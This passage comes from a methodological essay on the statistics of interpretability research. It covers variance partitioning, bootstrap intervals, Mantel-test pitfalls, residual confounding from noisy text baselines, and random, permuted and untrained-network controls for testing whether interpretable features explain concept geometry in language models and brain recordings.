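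The shared part is negative whenever the joint score is higher than the sum of the two separate scores. This can happen if a feature corrects an error in the text baseline, an effect statisticians call suppression. Suppose a coordinate tracks how pleasant an emotion is, while the encoder's best estimate of pleasantness also rises with the word's formality. Formality is unrelated to the coordinate, so a formality rating alone has an R² of 0. But the joint regression can use the rating to subtract formality from the encoder's estimate. If pleasantness and formality contribute equal variance to that estimate, text alone scores 0.50 and both together score 1, which makes the shared part −0.50. The gain is real, but it does not mean that the network represents formality on that axis.

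Overfitting can have the same effect. If the features alone score −0.10, and text scores 0.50 with or without them, the shared part is −0.10. The three original scores should therefore accompany the partition.

### Intervals from resampled concepts

The added R² can also be written as a sum over test concepts:

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[(y_i - \hat{y}_{T,i})^2 - (y_i - \hat{y}_{TF,i})^2\big]}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2}.$$

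Each term in the numerator is how much the features reduce the squared error for one concept. Sorting the concepts by this amount shows whether the gain is spread across many concepts or comes from a handful.

The bootstrap gives an interval for the gain. Each repetition draws as many concepts as the set contains, with replacement, and recomputes both scores from the existing predictions. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences between the scores form the interval. Both scores must use the same draw, because a concept that is hard for one predictor is usually hard for the other. If the folds keep near-synonyms together, the bootstrap should draw whole groups of near-synonyms.

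These intervals are often wide. Suppose the reduction in squared error, measured as a fraction of the coordinate's variance, has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.3 over 171 emotions. The standard error is then $0.3/\sqrt{171} \approx 0.023$, and the interval runs from about −0.025 to 0.065. Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the predictors. Refitting them on each draw would include that uncertainty, as long as all copies of a concept stay in the same fold.

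For pairwise similarities, the bootstrap should still draw concepts and then use all the pairs among them. The 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs, but each emotion is in 170 of them. If the vector for *afraid* happens to be unusual, 170 similarities change together. Drawing pairs independently would treat them as 170 separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, Schiekiera and colleagues found an increase from 0.569 to 0.587 on 499,500 test pairs, but those pairs come from only 1,000 nouns. When the bootstrap draws a concept twice, it should leave out the pair formed by the two copies, because that pair has a similarity of 1 in every table and would inflate the correlation.

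### Partial correlation and the Mantel test

RSA has its own version of added R². Let $r_{GF}$ be the correlation between the similarity tables for the geometry and the features, $r_{GT}$ the one for the geometry and the text, and $r_{FT}$ the one for the features and the text. The partial correlation is

$$r_{GF \cdot T} = \frac{r_{GF} - r_{GT}\,r_{FT}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GT}^2)(1 - r_{FT}^2)}}.$$

The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals we get by regressing the geometry and feature tables on the text table. If the features correlate with the geometry at 0.5 and both correlate with the text at 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22.

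Researchers often test such values with the Mantel test, which Mantel introduced in 1967. It shuffles the concepts in one table, as Geng and colleagues did with traits, and counts how often a shuffled correlation is at least as large as the real one. The partial Mantel test does the same with the partial correlation.

Guillot and Rousset (2011) show in *Dismantling the Mantel tests* that both Mantel tests can give far too many false positives. They simulated pairs of independent variables that each varied smoothly over a map, as temperature and vegetation might. They sampled both variables at 50 sites and ran the partial test with geographical distance as the control, using 10,000 shuffles per dataset. At the 5% level, the false positive rate should be 5%. When the variables were smoothest, it was 25% to 40%, and up to 55% with 200 sites. Four variants of the shuffling procedure gave the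 same results. In a more realistic simulation, with the elevations of 196 places in Cameroon and an artificial disease variable, the partial test had a false positive rate of 27.5%.

The tests fail because shuffling, which is meant to break any link between the variables, also destroys the smoothness of the shuffled variable. Two smooth variables often correlate by chance, since a few large regions of high and low values determine the correlation. This happens much less often when one of them is shuffled, so the shuffled correlations vary too little and an ordinary chance correlation looks extreme. Controlling for distance does not solve the problem, because a linear regression on distance removes only a small part of the smooth pattern.

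Activation coordinates and most ratings vary smoothly with meaning, much as spatial variables vary smoothly across a map. Guillot and Rousset state that any form of autocorrelation causes the same problem, so a partial Mantel test that controls for text similarity is likely to be unreliable too. Their error rates are for two-dimensional maps and may be higher or lower for concepts. The simple Mantel test is valid if at least one of the variables does not vary smoothly and both have the same statistical properties everywhere on the map, but concept data will rarely meet these conditions.

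One alternative they recommend is a mixed model, a regression whose errors may be correlated between nearby sites. For concepts, the text-similarity table could replace geographical distance in describing which errors are correlated. Another alternative is to test the features on held-out concepts and compare them with random features that are equally smooth.

The partial correlation is less of a problem than its p-value. In the condition with the most false positives, the partial correlation averaged 0.005, close to the true value of zero. The average was that close because the simulated variables were independent. Real features and activations both depend on meaning, so if the text baseline measures meaning imperfectly, the average partial correlation will be too high.

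### How a noisy baseline creates a gain

Residual confounding is an apparent effect that remains because the control variable was measured imperfectly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a partial correlation of 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of only 0.40, so controlling for them could not remove the whole effect of temperature. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths even after controlling for the ratings.

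The same thing happens with text baselines. Suppose a concept's coordinate equals a latent meaning $L$ with a variance of 1. Text and feature each measure $L$ with independent noise:

$$y = L, \qquad t = L + e_T, \qquad f = L + e_F.$$

If both noise variances are 0.5, the best prediction from text alone is $\tfrac{2}{3}t$. Its error, $\tfrac{1}{3}L - \tfrac{2}{3}e_T$, has variance $\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{4}{9}(0.5) = \tfrac{1}{3}$, so R² is 0.667. The best prediction from both measurements is $0.4t + 0.4f$. Its error, $0.2L - 0.4(e_T + e_F)$, has variance $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20$, so R² rises to 0.800.

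The feature has added 0.133 although it contains no information about the concept except $L$, which the text also measures. It helps because its noise is independent of the text's noise, and averaging two measurements cancels part of both. In general, with noise variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$,

$$R^2_T = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + 1/\sigma_T^2}, \qquad R^2_{TF} = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + 1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_F^2}.$$

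The table keeps the feature's noise variance at 0.5 and changes only the baseline.

| Noise variance of the text baseline | R² of text alone | R² of text and feature | Added R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.133 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.923 | 0.014 |

Every row uses the same feature, but its gain over the weakest baseline is 27 times its gain over the strongest. A weak baseline creates gains because it fails to capture part of the meaning, and any interpretable feature that correlates with meaning can supply some of what the baseline misses.

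Using more concepts makes the estimate of the gain more precise, but the gain is still spurious evidence that the feature contains something else. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives become more common as samples grow, and that they usually peak at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. In their calculations, a sample of 30,000 with a reliability of 0.8 and correlations of 0.2 gave a false positive rate of 25%.

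A feature's contribution can also be statistically significant with both a poor baseline and a good one. The feature explains 40% of the variance left by the noisy baseline and 15% of the variance left by the best one, which correspond to partial correlations of 0.63 and 0.39. With 100 concepts, both are well above the 5% significance threshold of about 0.2. The added R² of 0.014 shows more clearly how little the feature contributes.

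### Tracing the gain as the baseline improves

A single baseline cannot distinguish a feature with new information from one that merely repeats the text's information with different noise. A series of baselines, from static word vectors to an encoder on the full text, can often do so. Let $u = 1 - R^2_T$ be the share of variance that text leaves unexplained. If the feature only repeats the text's information, the formulas above give

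$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{u^2/\sigma_F^2}{1 + u/\sigma_F^2}.$$

For strong baselines, the gain shrinks with the square of $u$, so halving the unexplained variance cuts the gain to roughly a quarter. If the gain comes from residual confounding, it should follow this curve towards zero.

Features that add new information produce a different curve. Suppose a tenth of the coordinate's variance comes from a quantity that text doesn't measure, and the feature list measures it perfectly in addition to its noisy measure of $L$. With the same relative noise as before, the added R² falls from 0.22 to 0.113 as the baseline improves, and it levels off at 0.10. The researcher should plot the added R² against each baseline's score and look for such a plateau. Noise in the coordinates limits every score, so it is best to divide the scores by the coordinate's reliability before comparing them with either curve.

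Real baselines differ in content as well as noise, so the points will not lie exactly on a curve. The curve also does not show what role the text plays. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the same statistical test applies whether the control is a confounder, a step in the causal chain or a competing predictor, and the correlations alone cannot show which it is.

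Adding a second text encoder to the baseline is a simple check on the gain. If the second encoder adds as much as the features do, the gain is not evidence for anything specific to the features. In the example, a second encoder with independent noise of variance 0.5 would also raise R² from 0.667 to 0.800. With both encoders in the baseline, the feature's gain falls to 0.057. Real encoders share some of their errors, so a second one will usually raise R² by less than it does in this example.

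Westfall and Yarkoni also recommend models that include measurement error. When the reliability of a control is unknown, they repeat the analysis over a range of assumed values. For a text score with variance $s^2$ and an assumed reliability $\rho$, the model treats $(1-\rho)s^2$ as noise. In the example, the feature has a weight of 0.40 if we assume the text score is perfectly reliable, 0.25 at an assumed reliability of 0.8, and 0 at the true reliability of 0.667. A researcher can then report how unreliable the text baseline would have to be for the features' contribution to disappear.

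### Variance partitioning with brain recordings

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used variance partitioning to test a language model's activations as an explanation of brain activity. The interpretable dimensions were among the comparison models, so the roles are partly reversed from a test of what interpretable features add.

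Xu and colleagues obtained the activations by giving LLaMA3-70B a few definitions paired with the words they define, followed by a new definition. The vector for a concept is the second-to-last layer's activation just before the model produces the word. For the brain data, they used functional MRI responses from three people who viewed 8,740 images of 720 objects, and averaged the responses over all images of the same object. They fitted a ridge regression for each voxel and tested it by twenty-fold cross-validation, with different concepts in the training and test sets.

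One comparison embedding has 66 dimensions, which earlier researchers derived from 4.1 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. The others are FastText and DeConf, which combines word2vec with the dictionary database WordNet to give each sense of a word its own vector. Xu and colleagues used singular value decomposition to reduce the LLaMA vectors to the same number of dimensions as each comparison embedding, such as 300 for FastText. This prevents the LLaMA vectors from scoring higher merely because they have more dimensions. Xu and colleagues also divided each R² by the voxel's noise ceiling and left out voxels with a ceiling of 5% or less.

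| Comparison embedding | Added by LLaMA vectors | Added by comparison | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgements | From higher-level visual areas to early ones, including V1 | Mainly in low-level visual areas | Considerable, especially in higher-level areas |
| FastText | Substantial across the visual system | Minimal | Limited |

Xu and colleagues present these results as brain maps and give no overall figure for any of the parts. DeConf gave a similar pattern to FastText but predicted the brain data better. Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a second method. Before fitting, this method removes from both the LLaMA vectors and the brain responses everything the comparison embedding can predict.

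They conclude that the LLaMA vectors contain richer information than static word embeddings. The FastText result is weak evidence for this, because a difference in noise could produce much the same pattern. In the latent-meaning example, two representations with noise variances of 0.1 and 2 have a joint R² of 0.913. The more precise one adds 0.580 and the noisier one adds 0.004, even though both measure the same thing. Matching the number of dimensions does not equalise the noise, and the second method removes only what the noisy embedding captures.

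The two representations also come from different text, since LLaMA processed a definition of each object while FastText received only its name. DeConf's better performance suggests that specifying the intended word sense matters. A sentence encoder applied to the same definitions would be a fairer baseline, and the LLaMA vectors might add less beyond it.

Xu and colleagues strengthened the evidence that human judgements add something by identifying what the LLaMA vectors lack. When they used these vectors to predict each of the 66 dimensions, the predictions were worst for colour, followed by texture and shape. The LLaMA vectors also failed most often to predict people's choices when those choices depended on colour. Across the dimensions, less accurate predictions went with higher failure rates (a correlation of −0.822). Low-level visual areas process colour, texture and shape, and these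 are the areas where the human judgements improved the prediction.

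## Checking against random features, scrambled features and the score ceiling

A text-similarity baseline cannot show whether a gain depends on what the features mean. Fifty columns of meaningless numbers might add as much as fifty ratings if the analysis leaks information about the test concepts, or if capturing something that all concepts share is enough to raise the score. To test for this, the researcher replaces one part of the analysis and leaves the rest unchanged.

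| Control | Procedure | What it means if the control does as well as the real analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Replace the feature list with random numbers that have the same number of columns and the same share of zeros | The gain comes from the format of the list or from leakage |
| Permuted features | Give each concept the complete row of scores of another concept | The gain does not depend on which concept has which scores |
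| Training mean | Predict the training average for every concept | The score rewards what all concepts have in common |
| Untrained network | Compute the features or the geometry with random weights | The result does not depend on what the network learned |
| Self-mapping | Use the target as its own predictor | The method limits the score, so a better predictor might not raise it |

### Random and permuted features

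Random features should match the real ones in the number of columns and the distribution of each column (and, for brain recordings, the variance). For the 674 yes/no questions of Benara and colleagues, each random column would have the same share of ones as the question it replaces. The researcher then reruns the whole analysis, including the choice of penalties, a few hundred times.

If the scoring is correct, adding noise features doesn't raise held-out R² on average and usually lowers it slightly. A gain from noise therefore suggests an error, such as using the test concepts to select features. Suppose we search 61,521 latents for the ten that correlate best with a coordinate, using all 377 roles, and only then split the roles into folds. Even if every latent is pure noise, the best ones will correlate with the coordinate at about 0.2 by chance, and the ten together will appear to explain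 roughly 30% of the variance in the test roles. Random latents selected the same way will show the same gain, which reveals the mistake.

Permuted features keep more of the original structure than random features do. Each permutation shuffles whole sets of ratings among the concepts, so *ghost* might receive all the ratings of *reviewer*. The columns keep their distributions and their correlations with each other, and only the link between concepts and ratings is lost. If $b$ of $N$ permutations give an added R² at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(N+1)$.

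As in the Mantel test, shuffling also destroys the smoothness of the features, which makes this control too easy to beat. A stricter version shuffles only within broad groups, so *ghost* can swap with *wraith* but not with *reviewer*. The shuffled features still identify the group, so the real features do better only if they also capture differences within groups.

Another version of the scrambling test splits the feature scores into $s_i = Ae_i + r_i$, where $Ae_i$ is the part predicted from the text vector $e_i$. The researcher estimates $A$ on the training concepts, then shuffles only the remainder $r_i$ across concepts. If the gain remains, it came from helping the regression find useful directions in the text vectors, because the shuffled remainder no longer carries information about each concept.

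We can also make random features as smooth as real ones by taking random weighted sums of a text encoder's dimensions. The encoder should differ from the one in the baseline, because the baseline already contains every weighted sum of its own dimensions. If fifty ratings improve on the baseline no more than fifty of these sums do, the ratings' gain may come from residual confounding.

### Predicting human feature lists from word embeddings

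In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) applied several of these controls to a popular method for interpreting word embeddings. The method reverses the direction of an added R² test by predicting interpretable features from the embeddings. Researchers often treat accurate predictions as evidence that the embeddings contain those features.

The embeddings came from BERT's input layer, and the features came from three feature norms, which are lists of properties that people associate with words. The McRae norms have 541 nouns and 2,526 features, with an average of 13.4 features per noun. The Buchanan norms similarly list features for 4,436 words. The Binder norms instead rate 534 words on 62 scales, such as how strongly people associate the word with taste.

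The main method was partial least squares regression, which reduces each embedding to a few numbers (25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder) and predicts all the features from them. Herasimchyk and colleagues scored it by ten-fold cross-validation. For McRae and Buchanan, they took the ten features with the highest predicted values and computed F1, which combines precision and recall. If $h$ of the ten are correct and the word has $n$ features,

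$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{10 + n}.$$

For Binder, they used a rank correlation between predicted and true ratings.

| Target | Predicted from | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features | Themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled features | BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled features | Themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
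| Random numbers | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Word-length differences | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The ceiling on the McRae norms is surprisingly low. The method scores only 0.27 even when its input contains the answer, while a perfect top ten would score about 0.85 for a noun with 13.4 features. One reason is that 67% of the features each belong to only one noun, so when that noun is in the test set, no training example has the feature. But these features make up only about 23% of noun–feature pairs, so most of the loss probably comes from compressing 2,526 features into 25 numbers.

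The method loses most of the information in the norms, so BERT's score of 0.25 can be close to this ceiling even if its embeddings lack much of that information. Scores for different norms are also hard to compare, because each norm has its own ceiling, which depends on the settings. With 300 components instead of 80, BERT's score on the Buchanan norms rose from 0.18 to 0.21, almost the supposed limit of 0.22.

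The score for shuffled features, 0.10 on McRae, is harder to interpret because it is higher than the described procedure should allow. Each word received as many random features as it really has. If these were independent, equally likely draws from all 2,526 features, no predictor could average more than about 0.005 on held-out nouns, and a score of 0.10 requires more than one correct feature per noun. Herasimchyk and colleagues take the score to show that the method can partly predict random features. Perhaps the shuffling kept common features common, in which case listing the ten most common features for every noun would score well without any embedding. Testing a predictor that always outputs the training mean would have checked this.

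In another control, the researchers scrambled only the category labels in the McRae norms. For *raven*, they removed "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and added three random categories, which might include "fruit". F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they conclude that corrupting essential linguistic knowledge makes little difference. But *raven* keeps its other features, which still group it with other birds, and the score averages over all the features. Scoring the labels separately would be more informative, because it would show whether BERT predicts "bird" for *raven* better than it predicts "fruit".

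### Word lengths and the average profile

One control replaces each Binder rating with the difference in length between the concept's name and the scale's name. These differences don't measure meaning, but BERT predicted them with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that the correlation is this high because many of the values are tied.

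A constant average profile could explain much of this result. Suppose five scales have names of 4, 5, 6, 11 and 13 letters. For a three-letter concept, the differences in length are 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10. For a five-letter concept, they are 1, 0, 1, 6 and 8. The two profiles have a rank correlation of 0.82 because the two longest scale names are much longer than both concepts. A predictor that ignores the embedding and always returns the average profile would therefore do well on many concepts.

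This explanation assumes the correlation is computed across the 62 scales within each concept, as the paper's discussion of feature rankings suggests. If so, part of the 0.74 correlation for the real ratings may also come from predicting each scale's average rating, since some scales probably get high ratings for most words. Subtracting each scale's training mean from the predicted and true ratings before computing the correlation would remove this part.

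Neighbour accuracy, the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in the predicted and true feature tables, separates the two cases much better. It was 0.56 for the real ratings and 0.30 for the word-length differences. Random features scored 0.19, which is what chance would give if the researchers looked for neighbours within a single test fold of about 53 concepts (10/52). The real ratings therefore scored 0.37 above chance and the word-length differences 0.11. A constant profile would score only at chance, so BERT's vectors probably also contain some information about word length.

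Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the mapping recovers geometric similarity between concepts, but not the specific properties behind it. They argue that animals share many properties, so an embedding that only groups animals together will seem to contain those properties. This is a good reason to distrust an average score, but the experiments do not show that individual properties are missing. Neighbour accuracy stays the same if we rotate all the predicted vectors, so it does not measure whether any one property is right. Real features also scored far higher than shuffled ones on all three norms. A held-out R² for each property within a category, such as flying among birds, would test the conclusion more directly.

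*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, overstates the result. It says that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores" as the original ones, but its table repeats the values above, in which the shuffled scores are only 33% to 41% of the original scores.

### The ceiling for coordinates

When features predict coordinates, the sparsity of the norms limits the predictors, because a property that only one concept has cannot help predict the coordinates of any other concept. It no longer limits the targets, which are a few dense numbers.

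The ridge penalty creates another limit, separate from noise in the coordinates. To measure it, we predict a coordinate from the activations themselves. If $S$ is the sum of squared training coordinates on that axis, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ returns the true value multiplied by $S/(S+\lambda)$. Taking the average coordinate as zero, the highest possible score is

$$R^2_{\text{ceiling}} = 1 - \left(\frac{\lambda}{S+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

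With $\lambda = 10$, the ceiling is 0.99 for a component with $S = 100$ but only 0.31 for one with $S = 2$. A shared penalty that suits the leading components can therefore make a minor component look unpredictable. The researcher can report this ceiling next to each R² or check whether a separate penalty for the minor component raises its score.

### Random concepts and the shapes they form

Some claims about geometry concern shapes rather than predictions, and the natural control for these is to replace the concepts. Park and colleagues reported that categories such as mammals and birds form the corners of a polytope (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) in the language model Gemma 2B. They also found that the vector for a general concept is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a more specific concept. They measured this after whitening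 the unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score possible next tokens.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the original code with five nonsense categories of around 100 unrelated objects each, with emotion words, and with an untrained unembedding matrix. The nonsense categories also formed polytopes, as did animal categories in the untrained matrix. The perpendicular directions appeared in all three tests, even between joy and sadness, which we would expect to point in opposite directions.

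These results follow from the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$, and whitening makes real vectors more like random ones. The polytope test would also give a positive result for almost any set of concepts, because with so few points in so many dimensions, a point almost never falls inside the shape formed by the others.

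In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) seem at first to disagree. They took pairs such as *animal* and *bird* and measured the angle between the general concept's vector $p$ and the difference $w - p$, where $w$ is the specific concept's vector. The two were nearly perpendicular for true pairs, but clearly not when the general concepts were shuffled.

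A small example reconciles the two results. Suppose the vectors of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and a made-up category has their average as its vector $p$. Then $a \cdot p$ and $p \cdot p$ are both 1/3, so

$$p \cdot (a - p) = 0.$$

For a fourth perpendicular token $d$ outside the category, the product is −1/3 and the cosine is −0.5. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors for this argument, but the product for a member is zero only with the average.) So even a meaningless category passes the test with its own members and fails it with other tokens. This makes a nonsense category that contains the specific concept a stronger control than a shuffled parent, which is a weak one.

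The main test in Nava and Wyart's paper is harder to pass by accident. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet's record of which concepts are kinds of others. They then predicted the words' principal components from a single assumption, that words closer together in the tree co-occur more often. To compare the first $k$ predicted components $V_k$ with the real ones $U_k$, they computed

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\|U_k^{\top}V_k\|_F^2,$$

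which is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages $k/15$ for random directions. Both word2vec and Gemma scored well above a control with shuffled words. So the hierarchy in Gemma is not merely an effect of high dimension, but co-occurrence alone is enough to produce it. The same co-occurrence model also reproduces the nearly perpendicular pairs. A result can therefore pass a permutation test and still add nothing to a text baseline.

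### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network with random weights still receives the same text, so its activations reflect which words the text contains. If a feature list predicts the untrained network's geometry as well as the trained network's, the list probably describes the input rather than what the network learned. Another control is to take the features themselves from an untrained network. This is important for SAE latents because their labels make them look meaningful.

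In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of three randomised versions of each model. One version used the weights from before training. The other two used random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, one with the original token embeddings and one without. As a further control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent input.

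A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the random-input control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding that, in single-layer networks, these scores separate trained from random ones.

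The scores don't capture a difference in what the latents respond to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread across tokens. In the randomised models, latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in the trained model they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A list of latents from an untrained network is therefore much like a labelled word-overlap baseline. The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the revised version, Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks, but that high average scores are not evidence of this.

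Later work found a similar problem with the SAEs themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network (Gemma 2 2B) but fixed part of the SAE at random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed random. In another, the encoder stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher.

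| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of one latent as a concept classifier | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success in editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different SAE types and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The claim in the paper's summary that random baselines match trained SAEs depends mostly on the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A cosine of 0.8 still lets training determine 36% of a direction's squared length. A learned component of that size has a cosine of 0.6 with the final direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.06. The fully frozen versions are clearly less accurate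 at reconstruction and editing.

The classifier result matters most for feature lists, because a random decoder does as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Their random SAEs still process the trained network's activations, so the latents contain information about the geometry even if the labels are wrong. If the coordinates come from the same activations, almost any large set of latents should predict them well.

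To test whether the labelled latents matter, a researcher can train a second SAE on the same activations, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, but with its decoder frozen at random values. The researcher then selects latents from both SAEs by the same rule within each training fold. If the random-decoder latents improve on the text baseline as much as the original SAE's latents do, the improvement is not evidence for the labels.

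## When text similarity is a confound and when it is part of the explanation

A text baseline can make a correct explanation look worthless. Suppose a language model arranges animals by how dangerous they are, and a researcher tests this with danger ratings. A text encoder's vectors also reflect danger, because people write about wolves and sharks as dangerous animals. *Semantic projection* (2018) shows that even static word vectors reflect such properties. If the baseline already captures danger, adding the ratings can explain almost nothing more, even when danger determines how the model arranges the animals.

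Suppose danger explains 40% of a coordinate's variance, and text is related to the coordinate only through danger. If the text vectors capture 90% of the variance in danger, text alone has an R² of 0.36, and text and danger together have an R² of 0.40. Danger adds only 0.04, a tenth of what it explains, and a better text encoder would shrink that further. The gain could be just as small if the network arranged animals by wildness, danger merely correlated with wildness, and the encoder captured both. Apart from residual confounding, danger's contribution usually lies between the 0.04 it adds to text and the 0.40 it explains alone, and where it lies depends on why danger and text overlap.

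### Controls that contain the effect

Researchers who study how wording affects readers have the same problem. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives the example of testing whether positive reviews increase sales. Books and films sell at different rates, so the researcher controls for a vector of the whole review. But the vector also reflects words such as "loved" and "hated", which define whether the review is positive. Positive and negative reviews then never have similar vectors, so the researcher has no matching pairs to compare.

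Let $R_b$ be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could tell positive from negative reviews using the representation $b$. Neubrander and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\alpha \le e_b \le 1-\alpha) \le \frac{R_b}{\alpha},$$

where $e_b$ is the probability that a review is positive given its representation. If the error rate is 1% and $\alpha$ is 0.1, at most 10% of reviews have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so few are comparable.

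In 1,000 simulations with topic models, which describe a document by its mixture of topics, representations of the full text left 99.98% of documents outside this range. Deleting the words that define the treatment reduced this to 1.7% and cut the bias of the regression estimate from 0.019 to 0.009, for a true effect of 0.5. Erasing every linear trace of the treatment from the representation left the bias at 0.110, the same as with no control. The erased representation is uncorrelated with the treatment, so controlling for it in a linear regression doesn't change the estimate.

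*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes a way to estimate the effect despite the missing overlap. Neubrander and colleagues tried this approach on simulated outcomes for real Amazon reviews. Only 2% to 6% of reviews were in the comparable range, compared with 87% to 98% with masking, and masking had the lowest error in three of four settings.

Neither remedy works well for concept geometry. A researcher can delete "dangerous" from the definition of *wolf*, but the encoder's vector will still reflect danger because of the word *wolf* itself. If the researcher instead removes the danger direction from the text vectors, the ratings' gain equals the score they get alone, which is the upper end of the range. Researchers therefore need a causal argument for their choice of baseline.

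### Common cause, mediator or mere correlate

In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (2020), Cinelli, Forney and Pearl show that controlling for a variable can reduce bias, create it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the variables influence each other. Text can play several roles in the animal example.

| Role of text | How it would arise | What an added R² of zero supports |
|---|---|---|
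| Common cause | The way people write about wolves influences both the danger ratings and the network's coordinate | The ratings have no detectable link to the coordinate beyond their shared source |
| Mediator | The real danger of wolves influences what people write, and the network learns from that text | Text carries whatever effect danger has, and danger may still be the right explanation |
| Mere correlate | Dangerous animals happen to have longer definitions, which the network never processed | If the interval is narrow, danger probably has no effect on the coordinate, but a wide interval supports no conclusion |

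Controlling for text removes a spurious correlation if text is a common cause, but blocks the effect under study if text is a mediator. If text is only a correlate, controlling for it creates no bias but makes the estimate less precise, because it removes much of the variation in danger available to estimate its effect.

For a model trained only on text, any effect of real wolves on the geometry must pass through text. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that if one mediator carries the whole effect, controlling for it gives an estimate of exactly zero. Controlling for a perfect measure of the training text would therefore reduce the added R² of every real-world property to zero, including those that shaped the geometry. An encoder measures that text only partly, so controlling for it removes only part of the effect. People also learn about wolves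 from pictures and experience, so in brain recordings, danger can affect the geometry without going through text.

Whether text similarity is a confound depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that the network represents danger beyond how people use words, text is a confound and the added R² is the right measure. If the claim is only that the network arranges animals by danger, text is part of the explanation, because the network learned about danger from text. An added R² of zero refutes the first claim, within the precision of the test, but not the second.

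A control can also exaggerate an effect. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Controlling for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points, because education also lowers the risk by reducing smoking. Similarly, a feature's weight in a joint regression with text may be larger than its total effect or have the opposite sign. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* warns that unsuitable controls can make an estimate more biased than it would be with no control.

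Controlling for text similarity needs particular care when the network wrote the text. In Lu and colleagues' work, the chat model wrote the role responses, so their content is partly an effect of how it represents each role. Controlling for their similarity therefore means controlling for an effect of the outcome, which is the model's representation geometry. Cinelli and colleagues show that this generally biases the estimate but still gives a valid test of whether the effect is zero. If interpretable features improve on a text-encoder baseline built from these responses, the improvement is better evidence that the features are linked to the geometry than of how strong the link is.

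### Prediction without explanation

A text baseline can predict that *wraith* will be near *ghost* from the similarity of their descriptions, but even a perfect score would not show which of their shared properties matters. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) makes the same point about using language models to predict brain activity. Good predictions show that a linear readout can extract the relevant information, but not which components carry it.

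Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models predict brain responses well because they capture many different properties of language. A popular theory is that the match arises because both brains and models anticipate upcoming words, but Antonello and Huth found that this is not the only explanation, or even the best one.

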